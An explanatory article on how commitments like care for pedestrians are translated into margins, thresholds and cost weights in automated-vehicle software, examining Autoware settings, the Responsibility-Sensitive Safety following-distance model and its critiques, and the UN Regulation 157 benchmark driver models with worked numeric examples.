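# How Value Commitments Become Control Parameters in Automated Vehicles

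## From a stated value to a number in the controller

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for at least part of a journey. In some models a person must still watch the road and take over when needed, while driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel.

The people who build automated vehicles, license them or share the road with them state in ordinary or legal language how they expect the vehicles to behave, for example that they drive with reasonable care, protect vulnerable road users and obey traffic law. Such a statement is a value commitment. Software cannot act on it directly and instead uses control parameters, which are numbers that fix how the vehicle behaves, such as a following distance in metres or the confidence at which a shape in a camera image counts as a person. Someone has to translate the commitment into numbers, and many different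 numbers could fit its wording. The translation is faithful if the vehicle, using the chosen numbers, ranks and selects actions as the commitment requires in the situations it covers.

### From sensors to wheels

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate programs. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. A perception program finds and classifies the objects in the data and estimates where they are and how fast they are moving. A prediction program forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The planner then compares possible trajectories (each a path and the speed along it) for the ego vehicle, the one the software controls, and picks one. Finally, a control program turns the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

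Each stage passes a summary to the next. By the time the planner compares trajectories, a woman glancing over her shoulder at the kerb may have become a box with a position, a velocity and the label "pedestrian". *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the chief weaknesses of the modular design that planners may work on abstractions that discard information the sensors had captured. If the box doesn't record the glance, no setting in the planner can make the car respond to it.

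Many developers have therefore moved to end-to-end learning, in which they train the whole chain together on driving data. In 2024, a single neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules in Tesla's driver-assistance software. The parameters have mostly moved into the training process. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-stage version, in which the network first learns to imitate competent human drivers and then improves by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers have to decide what earns reward, typically larger safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions.

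Explicit limits also remain in the onboard software. The robotaxi company Waymo generates trajectories with a learned model, but a separate validation layer checks each one against hard physical constraints and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the learned model keeps compact descriptions of objects and road layout partly to make that checking possible.

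### Margins, thresholds, weights and reward coefficients

A commitment can end up in four kinds of parameter. A margin is a distance or time the vehicle keeps in reserve. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, one line in a text file sets the room the vehicle prefers to leave when steering round a car, and a tutorial cuts this margin from 0.5 m to 0.3 m so that a small vehicle can get past without leaving its lane. A threshold is a value at which behaviour switches, such as the detection confidence above which the planner treats something as a person. A weight sets how much one consideration counts against others when the planner compares trajectories. A reward coefficient plays a similar role during training, but nobody can find it in the car afterwards because its effect is spread across millions of learned values, and changing it means training again.

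Margins and thresholds usually enter the planner as constraints, and weights enter through a cost function. A constraint is a condition that a trajectory must meet to be allowed. A cost function gives each trajectory a number, which the planner minimizes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and the planner has two trajectories to choose from. Trajectory A passes her at 1.0 m with no delay. Trajectory B passes at 1.5 m and costs two seconds. The designers would like a gap of 1.5 m and write

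cost = w₁ × (seconds of delay) + w₂ × (metres short of 1.5 m)

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, A's total is 1.5 and B's is 2, so the car takes A. If w₂ rises to 5, A's total becomes 2.5 and the car takes B. The switch comes at w₂ = 4, where half a metre of room counts as much as two seconds. If the second term is replaced with a constraint that the gap be at least 1.2 m, A is ruled out, even if B delayed the car by a full minute. But the constraint treats a gap of 1.21 m and one of 3 m as equally good.

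Constraints can also conflict. On a narrow street with a parked van on one side and a pedestrian on the other, there may be no trajectory that keeps the gap, stays in the lane and keeps moving. Engineers commonly handle this by letting the planner break a constraint for a very large penalty. The constraint is then weighed against other penalties just when it matters most, and their relative sizes determine which rule the vehicle breaks.

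### Values, norms and requirements

Engineers in other fields have faced the same problem, and in 2013 the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel proposed a tool for it called the values hierarchy. The top level contains values, the most general descriptions of what is good or desirable. The middle level contains norms, which state what respecting a value means in a given context. The bottom level contains design requirements specific enough to build to.

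Van de Poel's best-known example concerns hens. As the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts it, the value is animal welfare, one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space, and the requirement is at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, which is less than a sheet of A4 paper. A farmer can meet the requirement exactly while a visitor to the barn doubts that the hens are faring well, and they can't resolve the disagreement by checking the number. When a listener at the lecture asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all, van de Poel agreed that the question mattered morally but said his method did not cover it.

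Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes conceptualising a value, which means saying what it is, from specifying it, which means turning it into norms and requirements for a particular setting. Privacy, for example, can mean secrecy or control over one's own data, and a health app designed for secrecy will differ from one designed for control before anyone has chosen a number. Care towards pedestrians is similarly ambiguous, since it might mean only not hitting them, or it might also include not frightening them and not making them wait.

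*Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) applies the hierarchy to self-driving vehicles: safety becomes the norm of minimising traffic deaths, and the norm becomes a software feature that always keeps a safe distance. The example is reasonable, but it also shows how much of a value can be lost from one level to the next. A count of deaths omits a cyclist whom the car has scared off the road, and a rule about distance alone does not limit how fast the car passes.

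One can also read the hierarchy upwards, by asking what each requirement is for, and this suggests a way to test whether the parameters reflect the commitment. If the commitment clearly ranks one trajectory above another, the parameters must do the same. For example, they must rank passing a child at 15 km/h with plenty of room above passing her at 50 km/h with very little. Where the commitment leaves the order open, the parameters may rank the trajectories either way, so quite different sets of numbers can be equally faithful to it. A set can also fail the test even if every number in it looks sensible alone, because the choice of trajectory depends on the combination.

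### "Take care around pedestrians"

Consider what happens to this commitment on its way down to four numbers.

The car must first detect the pedestrian. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a detector that puts the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame but 26% in the next, where it gives a road sign 67%, although a human could hardly tell the frames apart. With a detection threshold of 50%, the car misses the pedestrian in the second frame. A threshold of 20% keeps her in, but the car also mistakes more posts and bushes for people and will sometimes brake hard for them with traffic behind it. According to Autoware's *Crosswalk* documentation, perception sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a person, so the software has an option to ignore stationary objects that newly appear at crosswalks with traffic lights. That option could also exclude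 a real pedestrian who is standing still when the sensors first pick them up. An instruction to "take care" doesn't specify how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid missing one person. Part of that tradeoff may be settled before the software is written, since *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* (Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione, 2021) points out that a maker may fit a cheaper sensor even though a more expensive one would substantially improve the car's decisions.

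Developers must next choose a passing distance, such as one metre or one and a half, and decide whether it should be the same for a toddler as for a road worker. The Autoware tutorial on reducing the gap beside cars describes the gap as adjustable for any type of object "according to your preference", and the choice is indeed a matter of preference. Sometimes the car should not pass at any distance. Near a crosswalk, Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* does not steer round a pedestrian, because the car should stop there.

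The approach speed depends on the distance. Autoware's *Obstacle Slow Down* module interpolates in a straight line between two settings:

v = v_min + (v_max − v_min) × (l − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

Here l is the sideways distance from the obstacle to the car's path. If the designers choose 2 m/s at half a metre and 8 m/s at two metres (invented values again), the car passes someone 1.25 m away at 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. They can set the figures separately for pedestrians, bicycles and cars, for left and right, and for moving and stationary obstacles. But if slowing to the calculated speed would require braking harder than a separate limit allows, the module raises the speed. The braking limit therefore also affects how fast the car passes pedestrians, although its name doesn't mention them. In Autoware's *Road User Stop* the default deceleration limit is 2.5 m/s². A car braking at that rate from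 50 km/h needs about 39 m to stop, compared with about 19 m at twice the rate.

By default, the Autoware crosswalk module does not slow the car when nobody is in sight at a crossing. An optional feature slows it where something blocks the view, and the designers must then assume a speed for anyone who might step out. The software multiplies that speed by the car's travel time to the crossing to decide how far to either side to check for hidden areas. When the car is four seconds away, an assumed speed of 1 m/s gives 4 m, and 3 m/s, perhaps for a running child, gives 12 m.

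The last of these is the cost weight, w₂ in the kerb example. Setting it requires deciding how many seconds of delay a metre of room is worth, which a person who sincerely promises to take care around pedestrians has probably never considered.

### How meaning gets lost

The controller may leave out a relevant consideration. The crosswalk module yields only when the pedestrian light is green or its state is unknown, so its rule does not cover a person crossing on red, though other parts of the software may respond to him. Most people would say that the commitment still covers him. Omissions are hard to spot because the settings file has no line for a missing consideration.

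A threshold can make a car respond differently to nearly identical situations. With the settings Autoware uses to illustrate its yield rule, the car need not stop if it will reach the conflict point more than four seconds before the pedestrian. A car two seconds away therefore stops for a pedestrian who is 5.9 seconds away but not for one who is 6.1 seconds away, although the danger to each is nearly the same. The car needs some cutoff to decide whether to stop, but nothing in the value commitment changes abruptly at four seconds, and the car's behaviour near the cutoff will look arbitrary to people on the pavement.

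Turning values into controller parameters sets an exchange rate between goals that people regard as incomparable. Van de Poel lists several ways for designers to handle conflicting values. One is to put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, as a cost function does. Another is to set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all, as constraints do. Constraints avoid an explicit exchange rate, but choosing a minimum gap of 1.2 m when 1.5 m was possible still reflects somebody's view of how much the extra 30 cm would have compromised other goals.

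An assumption about other road users may be wrong. The crosswalk module stops yielding after a set time and drives on, so that the car does not wait forever for someone who is only standing near a crossing. This timeout is based on the assumption that a person who has stood still that long does not intend to cross. That is usually true, but an elderly man may need longer to start crossing, and he is among the people the commitment was most obviously meant to cover.

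Finally, the executed motion can differ from the planned one because brakes take time to act and tyres slip. The software can also cause a difference. The crosswalk module decides whether to yield before the rest of the planning has fixed the car's speed, so it assumes a constant velocity. If a later step slows the car, the car arrives later than predicted and the four-second margin shrinks. Autoware lists this as a known issue that makes yielding sometimes too aggressive and sometimes too conservative.

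### The semantic gap

These losses can all occur without a bug, because a program can meet its specification and still pass a pedestrian in a way that nobody who made the commitment would accept. Burton and colleagues call the difference between intended and specified behaviour the semantic gap, and they trace it to three causes: city streets are too varied and changeable to describe completely in advance, the systems are themselves complex and hard to predict, and decisions that used to rest on a driver's judgement now have to be in the specification. For example, a human driver crosses a solid line to get round an obstacle when that seems sensible, but someone must write down in advance when it is sensible for an automated car to do so.

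Machine learning can produce behaviour that nobody knows how to specify. Burton and colleagues argue that when the intended behaviour is hard to write down, it is also hard to show that the learned behaviour matches it.

Conventional safety engineering does not catch the problem either. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and a car that drives on because its four-second rule allowed it has not malfunctioned. ISO 21448 addresses the safety of the intended functionality. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, single out this class of risk because growing complexity leaves its safety assurance uncertain.

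Most of the remedies that Burton and colleagues found in use restrict what the vehicle does, and so give up some of its intended use. Developers keep it to mapped districts or to certain stretches of highway in good weather, confine machine learning to narrow tasks, or have the car pull over when a situation is ambiguous. Burton and colleagues also expect the specification to need amending after deployment, as engineers see how the vehicles behave in traffic and how attitudes to acceptable safety vary between countries. A passing distance that accurately reflects the stated value in one city may therefore need changing in another.

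## How Responsibility-Sensitive Safety turns duty of care into distances

In tort law, the branch of law under which injured people sue for compensation, anyone whose actions could harm others owes them a duty of care and must act with "reasonable care". This standard specifies no distances, and courts decide what it requires one accident at a time, with answers that change as society's expectations do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that set out to define reasonable care in advance, using formulas that a car can check while it drives. All three worked for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems and was bought by Intel that year.

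"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for formulas partly on the grounds that test driving could not show whether a car is safe enough. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving. If the public demands that machines be a thousand times safer, which is the paper's guess, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars meet that standard, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning code. The paper also rules out promising that a car will never be in an accident, since a car boxed in by highway traffic can't stop other cars from hitting it. RSS has the weaker aim that a car following it should never cause an accident and should leave enough room to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

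### What the model had to achieve

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their interpretation of the duty of care to be sound, useful and verifiable. A sound interpretation matches how people understand the law, and they also wanted to prove that nobody would collide if everybody followed it. A useful interpretation lets the car drive with some agility and keep up with traffic. Their example of one that isn't useful requires drivers never to make anyone else adjust. Such a driver could change lanes only into gaps that would stay open if all the other cars carried on as before, which in most societies would hold everyone up. An interpretation is verifiable if engineers can prove that a car complies with it without having to trace whether an innocent-looking move will cause a crash much later.

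Soundness is close to faithful translation. Usefulness and verifiability are extra demands, and both of them change what "careful" ends up meaning.

The model formalizes five common-sense rules. Drivers should not run into the car ahead or cut in recklessly. They should treat right of way as something others give them, take care where they can't see far, and prevent a crash whenever they can do so without causing another. The last rule can override ordinary traffic rules. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* gives the example of a car that veers into the next lane, regardless of the lane markings, because an object has suddenly appeared in its path.

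### The safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane and the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car needs a moment to react, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes too, though perhaps less hard than the car in front. The safe distance is the smallest gap that lets it stop without touching:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

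If the result is negative, d_min is zero. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ (rho), the rear car's response time
- a_accel, the most that the rear car accelerates during the response time
- b_min, the least deceleration that the rear car applies once it responds
- b_max, the greatest deceleration that the front car applies

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

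### The proper response and the proof

Once the gap falls below d_min, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must make the "proper response". For ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a_accel. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is stationary and the gap is unsafe, it must remain stationary. The front car's only duty is not to brake harder than b_max.

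Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each such rule as a condition paired with a manoeuvre. The car can check the condition from current positions and speeds, and the manoeuvre avoids a collision if the car starts it while the condition still holds. The car can then compare two distances in the present instead of predicting whether a crash will happen.

The proof for a single lane uses induction. It shows that one stretch of driving is safe, then uses that result to show that the next stretch is safe too.

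1. The rear car moves off only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap stays safe, the cars are not touching.
3. Suppose the gap becomes unsafe. At that instant it equals d_min, which is enough room for the worst that the front car may do. The proper response therefore ends without contact, either with a safe gap or with the rear car at a standstill.
4. Either way the car is back at the first or second step, and the argument repeats for the rest of the journey.

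In heavier traffic, the ego vehicle does the calculation separately for each car around it. Each result sets an upper limit on its acceleration, and it obeys the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out how much this approach depends on the exact rules. If drivers also had to speed up a little when somebody approached fast from behind, a driver might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front. Resolving that conflict would require a different and more computationally demanding method. So under the basic rule, a driver's only duty to a tailgater is not to brake too hard, although many people would think it careful to ease forward if the road ahead were clear. The rule leaves this out to keep the proof tractable, not because the duty of care requires the omission.

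### The same proof for very different gaps

Let both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 s, the rear car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Before it brakes, the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 m to stop, while the front car needs 25 m. The safe distance is about 40.4 m. Changing one number at a time gives:

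| Change | Safe distance | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 2.0 |
| Own braking at least 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 1.1 |
| Response time 1 s | 56.5 m | 2.8 |
| Front car may brake at up to 12 m/s² | 48.7 m | 2.4 |
| No limit on the front car's braking | 65.4 m | 3.3 |

The same proof applies to every row and shows that cars within the chosen limits will not collide, whatever those limits are. Depending on the limits, a car can comply with RSS by keeping a distance of 22 m or 65 m, though a nervous passenger would find 22 m too close.

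In a remark on the formula, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that its parameters control the trade-off between soundness and usefulness. The rear car can't know exactly how hard the car ahead can brake. If designers set b_max, the assumed limit on that braking, very high, few real cars will exceed it and the guarantee will hold more often, but the rear car will stay far back. With no limit, it must treat every vehicle in front as if it were already standing still, and traffic can't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulation should fix reasonable values, since the values amount to a list of what one driver may assume about another. They add that the values can differ between robots and people, and between dry roads and ice. The later standard IEEE 2846 addresses part of the task of fixing these values.

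Regulators would also need to agree on what the symbols mean. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* defines b_min as the least braking that a human driver would reasonably use in the situation. Hasuo defines it as the maximum comfortable braking rate, and *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) defines it as the car's minimum braking capability. A comfortable braking rate is different from the weakest braking that worn brakes can produce, so engineers using different definitions would put different numbers into the same formula while all reporting that they had implemented RSS.

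### Sideways, at junctions and out of sight

Two cars can collide only if they are close sideways as well as lengthways, so RSS also has a lateral safe distance that works in the same way. Each car may accelerate towards the other up to a limit during its response time and must then stop drifting, leaving a small margin between them. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. If two cars are side by side and one drifts over, it must stop drifting. If they are already in line and the gap shrinks, the rear car must brake.

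For lateral distances, an assumption about drivers can be derived largely from the width of the lanes. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies an open-source RSS library, considers two cars, each 2 m wide, in the middle of adjacent 3 m lanes. Each has half a metre to the lane line. Cars can swerve hard, but if the software allowed for that, it would treat ordinary traffic in the next lane as a danger. Intel therefore worked backwards from the half metre and, assuming a two-second response time for human drivers, arrived at a sideways acceleration of at most 0.2 m/s². *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which tests formal descriptions of dangerous traffic on German highway recordings, assumes quite different drivers, with a sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and a response time of 0.6 s, but each car drifts about as far and the resulting gap is nearly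 the same.

At a junction, one route has priority. A car on the minor road must be able to stop before it enters the path of a car on the main road, and as long as it can, traffic on the main road drives normally. But priority does not excuse hitting someone who is already in the way. If a car has a red light but is stuck in the middle of the junction, a driver with a green light must brake if there is room.

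RSS treats pedestrians the same way, with different parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a person standing in a residential street, where pedestrians have priority. If she needs half a second to react and can speed up and slow down at 2 m/s², she might move 50 cm, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. This is far less than the metre or more that most people would want from a passing car, because the circle is meant only to prevent a collision. In another example, the pedestrian is on the pavement at a crossing and has a red light. RSS allows the car to continue without slowing down, on the assumption that she will stay there. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. The priority rule doesn't take account of a pedestrian's age or attention, whereas a careful human driver would probably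 look at her first, and would slow down for a six-year-old or for someone staring at a phone.

Road users the ego vehicle can't see are harder to handle. If it had to allow for a car at any speed behind every building, it could never pull out of a side road. RSS lets it assume that hidden road users keep within certain speeds, which depend on the place and on who has priority. Under the same provision, it may assume that a hidden pedestrian, such as a child behind a parked car, will not jump out in front of it.

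Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) often bases its assumptions about what is reasonable on what drivers already do. One example is a car that swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle to the car behind. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a follower that can brake at 10 m/s² would need a gap of about 45 m to stop in time. RSS excludes this requirement as too defensive because highway drivers commonly keep much smaller gaps. But a well-known German rule of thumb for careful drivers sets the gap in metres at half the speedometer reading, which is 54 m at that speed, about 9 m more than the gap RSS treats as too defensive.

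### Fitting the numbers to real traffic

Researchers have tried to choose the parameters from recordings of people driving. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* uses highD, a dataset of vehicle movements filmed by drone above German highways, but takes b_min from the half-the-speedometer rule rather than from brake measurements. Its values are ρ = 0.6 s, a_accel = 5, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8 m/s². At 100 km/h, these values give a gap of about 48 m, compared with 50 m under the rule.

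Naumann and colleagues also used highD to choose both lengthways and sideways parameters. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) says the resulting values allow thorough safety checks without impeding traffic. *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways* (Königshof, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) examines overtaking.

Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*, used naturalistic driving data, which is recorded on people's everyday journeys. Lin and colleagues report that Xu's team calibrated RSS for cut-ins, in which another car moves into the gap ahead, and built it into an adaptive cruise control. Hasuo quotes a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of 4 and 8 m/s² from an earlier version of the study.

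The largest test of these comes from Shanghai. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) draws on 6,146 episodes of one car following another, 5,923 of them normal and 223 safety-critical. A later study with data from the same project, *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025), describes RSS as tending to be overly conservative and modifies the formula to shorten the gap. In Los Angeles, *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) fits the parameters by optimization, using both safe and safety-critical driving so that the method does not need a large number of crash records.

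The required distance depends heavily on which published values are used. For two cars at 20 m/s, the formula gives 32.0 m with the German values above and 34.1 m with those Hasuo quotes. With Intel's suggested starting values (a response time of 1 s, acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s², and braking of 4 and 8 m/s²), it gives 65.8 m. Half the speedometer reading of 72 km/h would be 36 m. Intel calls its values a conservative starting point and says that they may need adjusting. In one of its examples, at 50 km/h with a two-second response time, allowing for acceleration of about 4 m/s² during the response doubles the required gap from 40 m to about 80 m. German drivers commonly aim for 25 m at that speed.

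Calibration alone can't establish which of these distances is careful, because it shows how people drive, and the recorded drivers include tailgaters. Someone has to judge what counts as reasonable care in order to decide which drivers to learn from, or how many of them the formula may class as dangerous. The finding that RSS is too conservative needs the same caution, since a gap that looks excessive next to ordinary traffic may still be what a court would expect.

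### Ice, worn brakes and a case the formula misses

Koopman and colleagues accept the physics of RSS but ask whether a car can determine its inputs. Intel, which employed co-author Weast, funded the work to check and improve the model.

How hard a car can brake depends on its tyres and the surface under each of them. Steering through a bend uses up grip that would otherwise slow the car, gravity works against the brakes on a downhill slope, and brakes fade when they overheat. The car in front may have better tyres than the ones its maker fitted, and on a snowy road it may brake in a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. To keep the gap safe in every case, the formula must use the worst value of every factor at once. For two cars at 25 m/s, with the follower on ice and the leader on a good surface, the required gap is more than half a kilometre, which nobody would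 accept on a warm summer day.

Their answer is to divide driving conditions into many small domains, such as flat dry road or a hill with patches of ice, each with its own braking limits and safe distance. The proof then holds inside each domain, but it is uncertain whether the car has picked the right one. They propose to make that choice with probabilities. The risk that a parked car hides a child about to run out is higher when children are playing nearby than in the middle of the night, and when a ball rolls into the street the car should slow to a crawl. If drivers assumed a hidden child behind every parked car, city traffic would come to a standstill. Using probabilities is closer to what most people mean by care than always letting the car assume that no hidden pedestrian will jump out. However, the child's safety now depends on a probability estimate, which the proof does not cover.

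Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can fail when the follower brakes harder than the leader, a case the original proof excludes by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max. If the follower in the worked example brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 4 m/s², the formula gives a negative distance, so any gap counts as safe. But the follower closes 0.75 m during its half-second response and a further 1.1 m before it slows to the leader's speed. If the gap was under about 1.9 m, the follower hits the leader while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is well behind the leader's. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula for such cases.

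*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) examines the duties in RSS rather than the distances. It writes some of the RSS rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which can separate what a car ought to do from what it does. The paper derives consequences from these rules that a designer would not want, so a set of rules can need repair even if every number in it is right.

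### Later changes to the model

*Towards a Formal Model for Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (Elli and Weast, 2021) surveys proposed enhancements to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and critiques of it. Many of the enhancements are meant to shorten the distances it requires.

The modified formula in the 2025 Shanghai study, for example, drops the assumption that the follower may be accelerating as hard as it can when the leader brakes. Lin and colleagues say it instead uses the follower's own acceleration a moment earlier, if positive, and adds a fixed gap for when the cars are at rest. In the worked example, this cuts the distance for a car at steady speed from 40.4 m to 35.0 m, not counting the fixed gap. Intel had considered a similar shortcut for its library, based on whether the car plans to accelerate, but decided against it. A car can speed up when it hasn't planned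 to, for instance on a slope, and if the formula became a regulation, the distance would be binding whatever the car had planned. Intel's objection seems right where the aim is a guarantee, although a regulator who cared more about traffic flow might knowingly accept the shorter distance.

De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki show in *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving* that a car can safely follow more closely if it can swerve into the next lane as well as brake. This works only if the next lane has room, so the car's following distance depends on the traffic beside it.

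Lin and colleagues consider the original rules too basic for merging and for emergencies in which several cars must cooperate. They add rules for both and build them into a planner. In simulation, the planner shortened the merging distance by 53% and the merging time by 73.5%.

The response time has also become less predictable as developers consider moving computation out of the car. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) study a vehicle that sends its trajectory planning to a nearby server. The wireless link adds delay, so the same gap can be safe when the car plans for itself and unsafe when the server does. The researchers therefore add a third state, "guarded", between safe and dangerous. In the worked example, suppose that the response time is 0.5 s with the car's own computer and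 1 s with the server. When the gap is above 56.5 m, the car may rely on the server. Between 56.5 m and a little over 40 m, it is in the guarded state and gets its own planner ready. At shorter distances, it takes planning back and makes the proper response. The small margin above 40 m allows for the time it takes to switch. The researchers tested the scheme in simulation and on a real vehicle.

Hasuo suggests using RSS as a supervisor that overrides a more complex controller when the vehicle is about to get closer than the safe distance, which makes RSS a kind of shield.

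### Who is to blame

RSS assigns responsibility as well as distances. A road user is responsible for an accident if it did not make the proper response, so the parameters that set how far back a car must keep also determine whether it was at fault in a crash.

Mobileye has a commercial interest in that result. Its paper on pre-crash scenarios applies RSS to 37 typical situations that cover about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes in US data from 2004, to show that the model's verdicts match those of a human observer. Mobileye hopes the work will lead to a formal "seal of safety" that carmakers can use to limit the risk of putting automated vehicles on public roads. It also expects such vehicles to be responsible for accidents at a rate 1,000 times better than human-driven ones. A more lenient definition of fault can also improve that rate, because it counts only accidents for which the vehicle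 is responsible.

Mobileye concedes that RSS sometimes puts the whole blame on a car with right of way where people would divide it. It argues that the model errs against the automated vehicle and will never clear it where people would blame it. Whether that is true depends on b_max. Suppose a regulator sets b_max at 8 m/s², the value in Intel's defaults. By Intel's own account, modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². A driver sees a child run into the road and brakes at 10 m/s², and an automated car that was keeping its RSS distance hits her from behind. Under RSS, she is responsible and the automated car is not, because she braked harder than b_max. Most people would probably blame the automated car instead. To match that judgement, the regulator would have to raise b_max to 12 m/s², which would increase the following distance in the worked example from 40.4 m to 48.7 m.

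## Legal standards of careful driving and the numbers that stand for them

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left it to regulators to decide what one driver may assume about another. A United Nations regulation has already fixed numbers of this kind for motorway driving. Britain and a newer UN regulation state the standard in words and ask the manufacturer to show that its vehicle meets it. All three sets of rules compare the vehicle with the same imaginary "competent and careful" human driver (in Britain, usually "careful and competent"). The UK government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that this is also the legal benchmark for human driving.

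### The driver model in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The first version took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, and the current series of amendments allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to the regulation.

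An active system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Annex 3 offers a simulated human driver as guidance for deciding what is preventable. If the simulated driver avoids a crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated system must avoid it too. If the simulated driver crashes, the system is excused, although under the annex, automated systems are still expected to avoid some of these crashes. The method covers three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves away and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly.

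The annex contains two such drivers, and either may serve as the benchmark. For a cut-in, their main settings are:

| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to react when | the other car's centre is over 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | a predicted path conflict coincides with too small a gap |
| Perception time | 0.4 s | none |
| Reaction delay | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
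| Full braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), reached in 0.6 s | 6 m/s², reached in about 0.5 s |

Model 1 treats the first 0.375 m of sideways movement as ordinary wandering. It brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below two seconds. Its braking rises to 0.85 g once the two cars fully overlap. Neither driver can swerve.

Model 2 is meant to anticipate. It calculates two scores between 0 and 1, one for a gap smaller than a defensive driver would keep (P) and one for an imminent crash (C). When C is zero, it brakes at 4P m/s². Otherwise it brakes at (4 + 2C) m/s². The distances used to calculate P come from a formula similar to the RSS formula, with the other car's hardest braking set at 7 m/s². The UN has therefore chosen a value for b_max that is lower than Intel's 8 m/s², but it applies only to the benchmark. The binding text requires the system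 to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in too close.

The regulation's binding text also sets minimum following distances for speeds up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, behind the car in front. The RSS settings in the earlier example would give about 30 m. Above 60 km/h, the regulation refers manufacturers to each country's traffic rules.

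### One cut-in, two verdicts

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a car travelling at 15 m/s in the next lane moves in front of it. The gap closes at 10 m/s. When the slower car's centre passes the 0.375 m mark, the gap is 21.5 m.

Model 1's driver takes 1.15 s to perceive the risk and react, and in that time the gap to the slower car shrinks by 11.5 m. It shrinks by about 5.5 m more while the braking builds up, and by another 3.9 m at full braking before the speeds match. The total is just under 21 m, which leaves half a metre between the cars. Under Model 1 the crash is therefore preventable, and an automated car that hits the slower car has failed.

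If the reaction delay is 0.85 s instead of 0.75 s, the driver needs another metre that isn't available and hits the slower car at roughly 10 km/h. The same crash now counts as unpreventable, so an automated car that has it is excused.

Changing the other settings can reverse the result again. The calculation assumes 0.774 g. At 0.85 g, the driver with the longer delay avoids the crash by about 13 cm. Model 2 would need only about 18 m even if its reaction began at the same moment, so under that model the crash counts as preventable with either delay. The annex doesn't specify which model takes precedence when their results differ.

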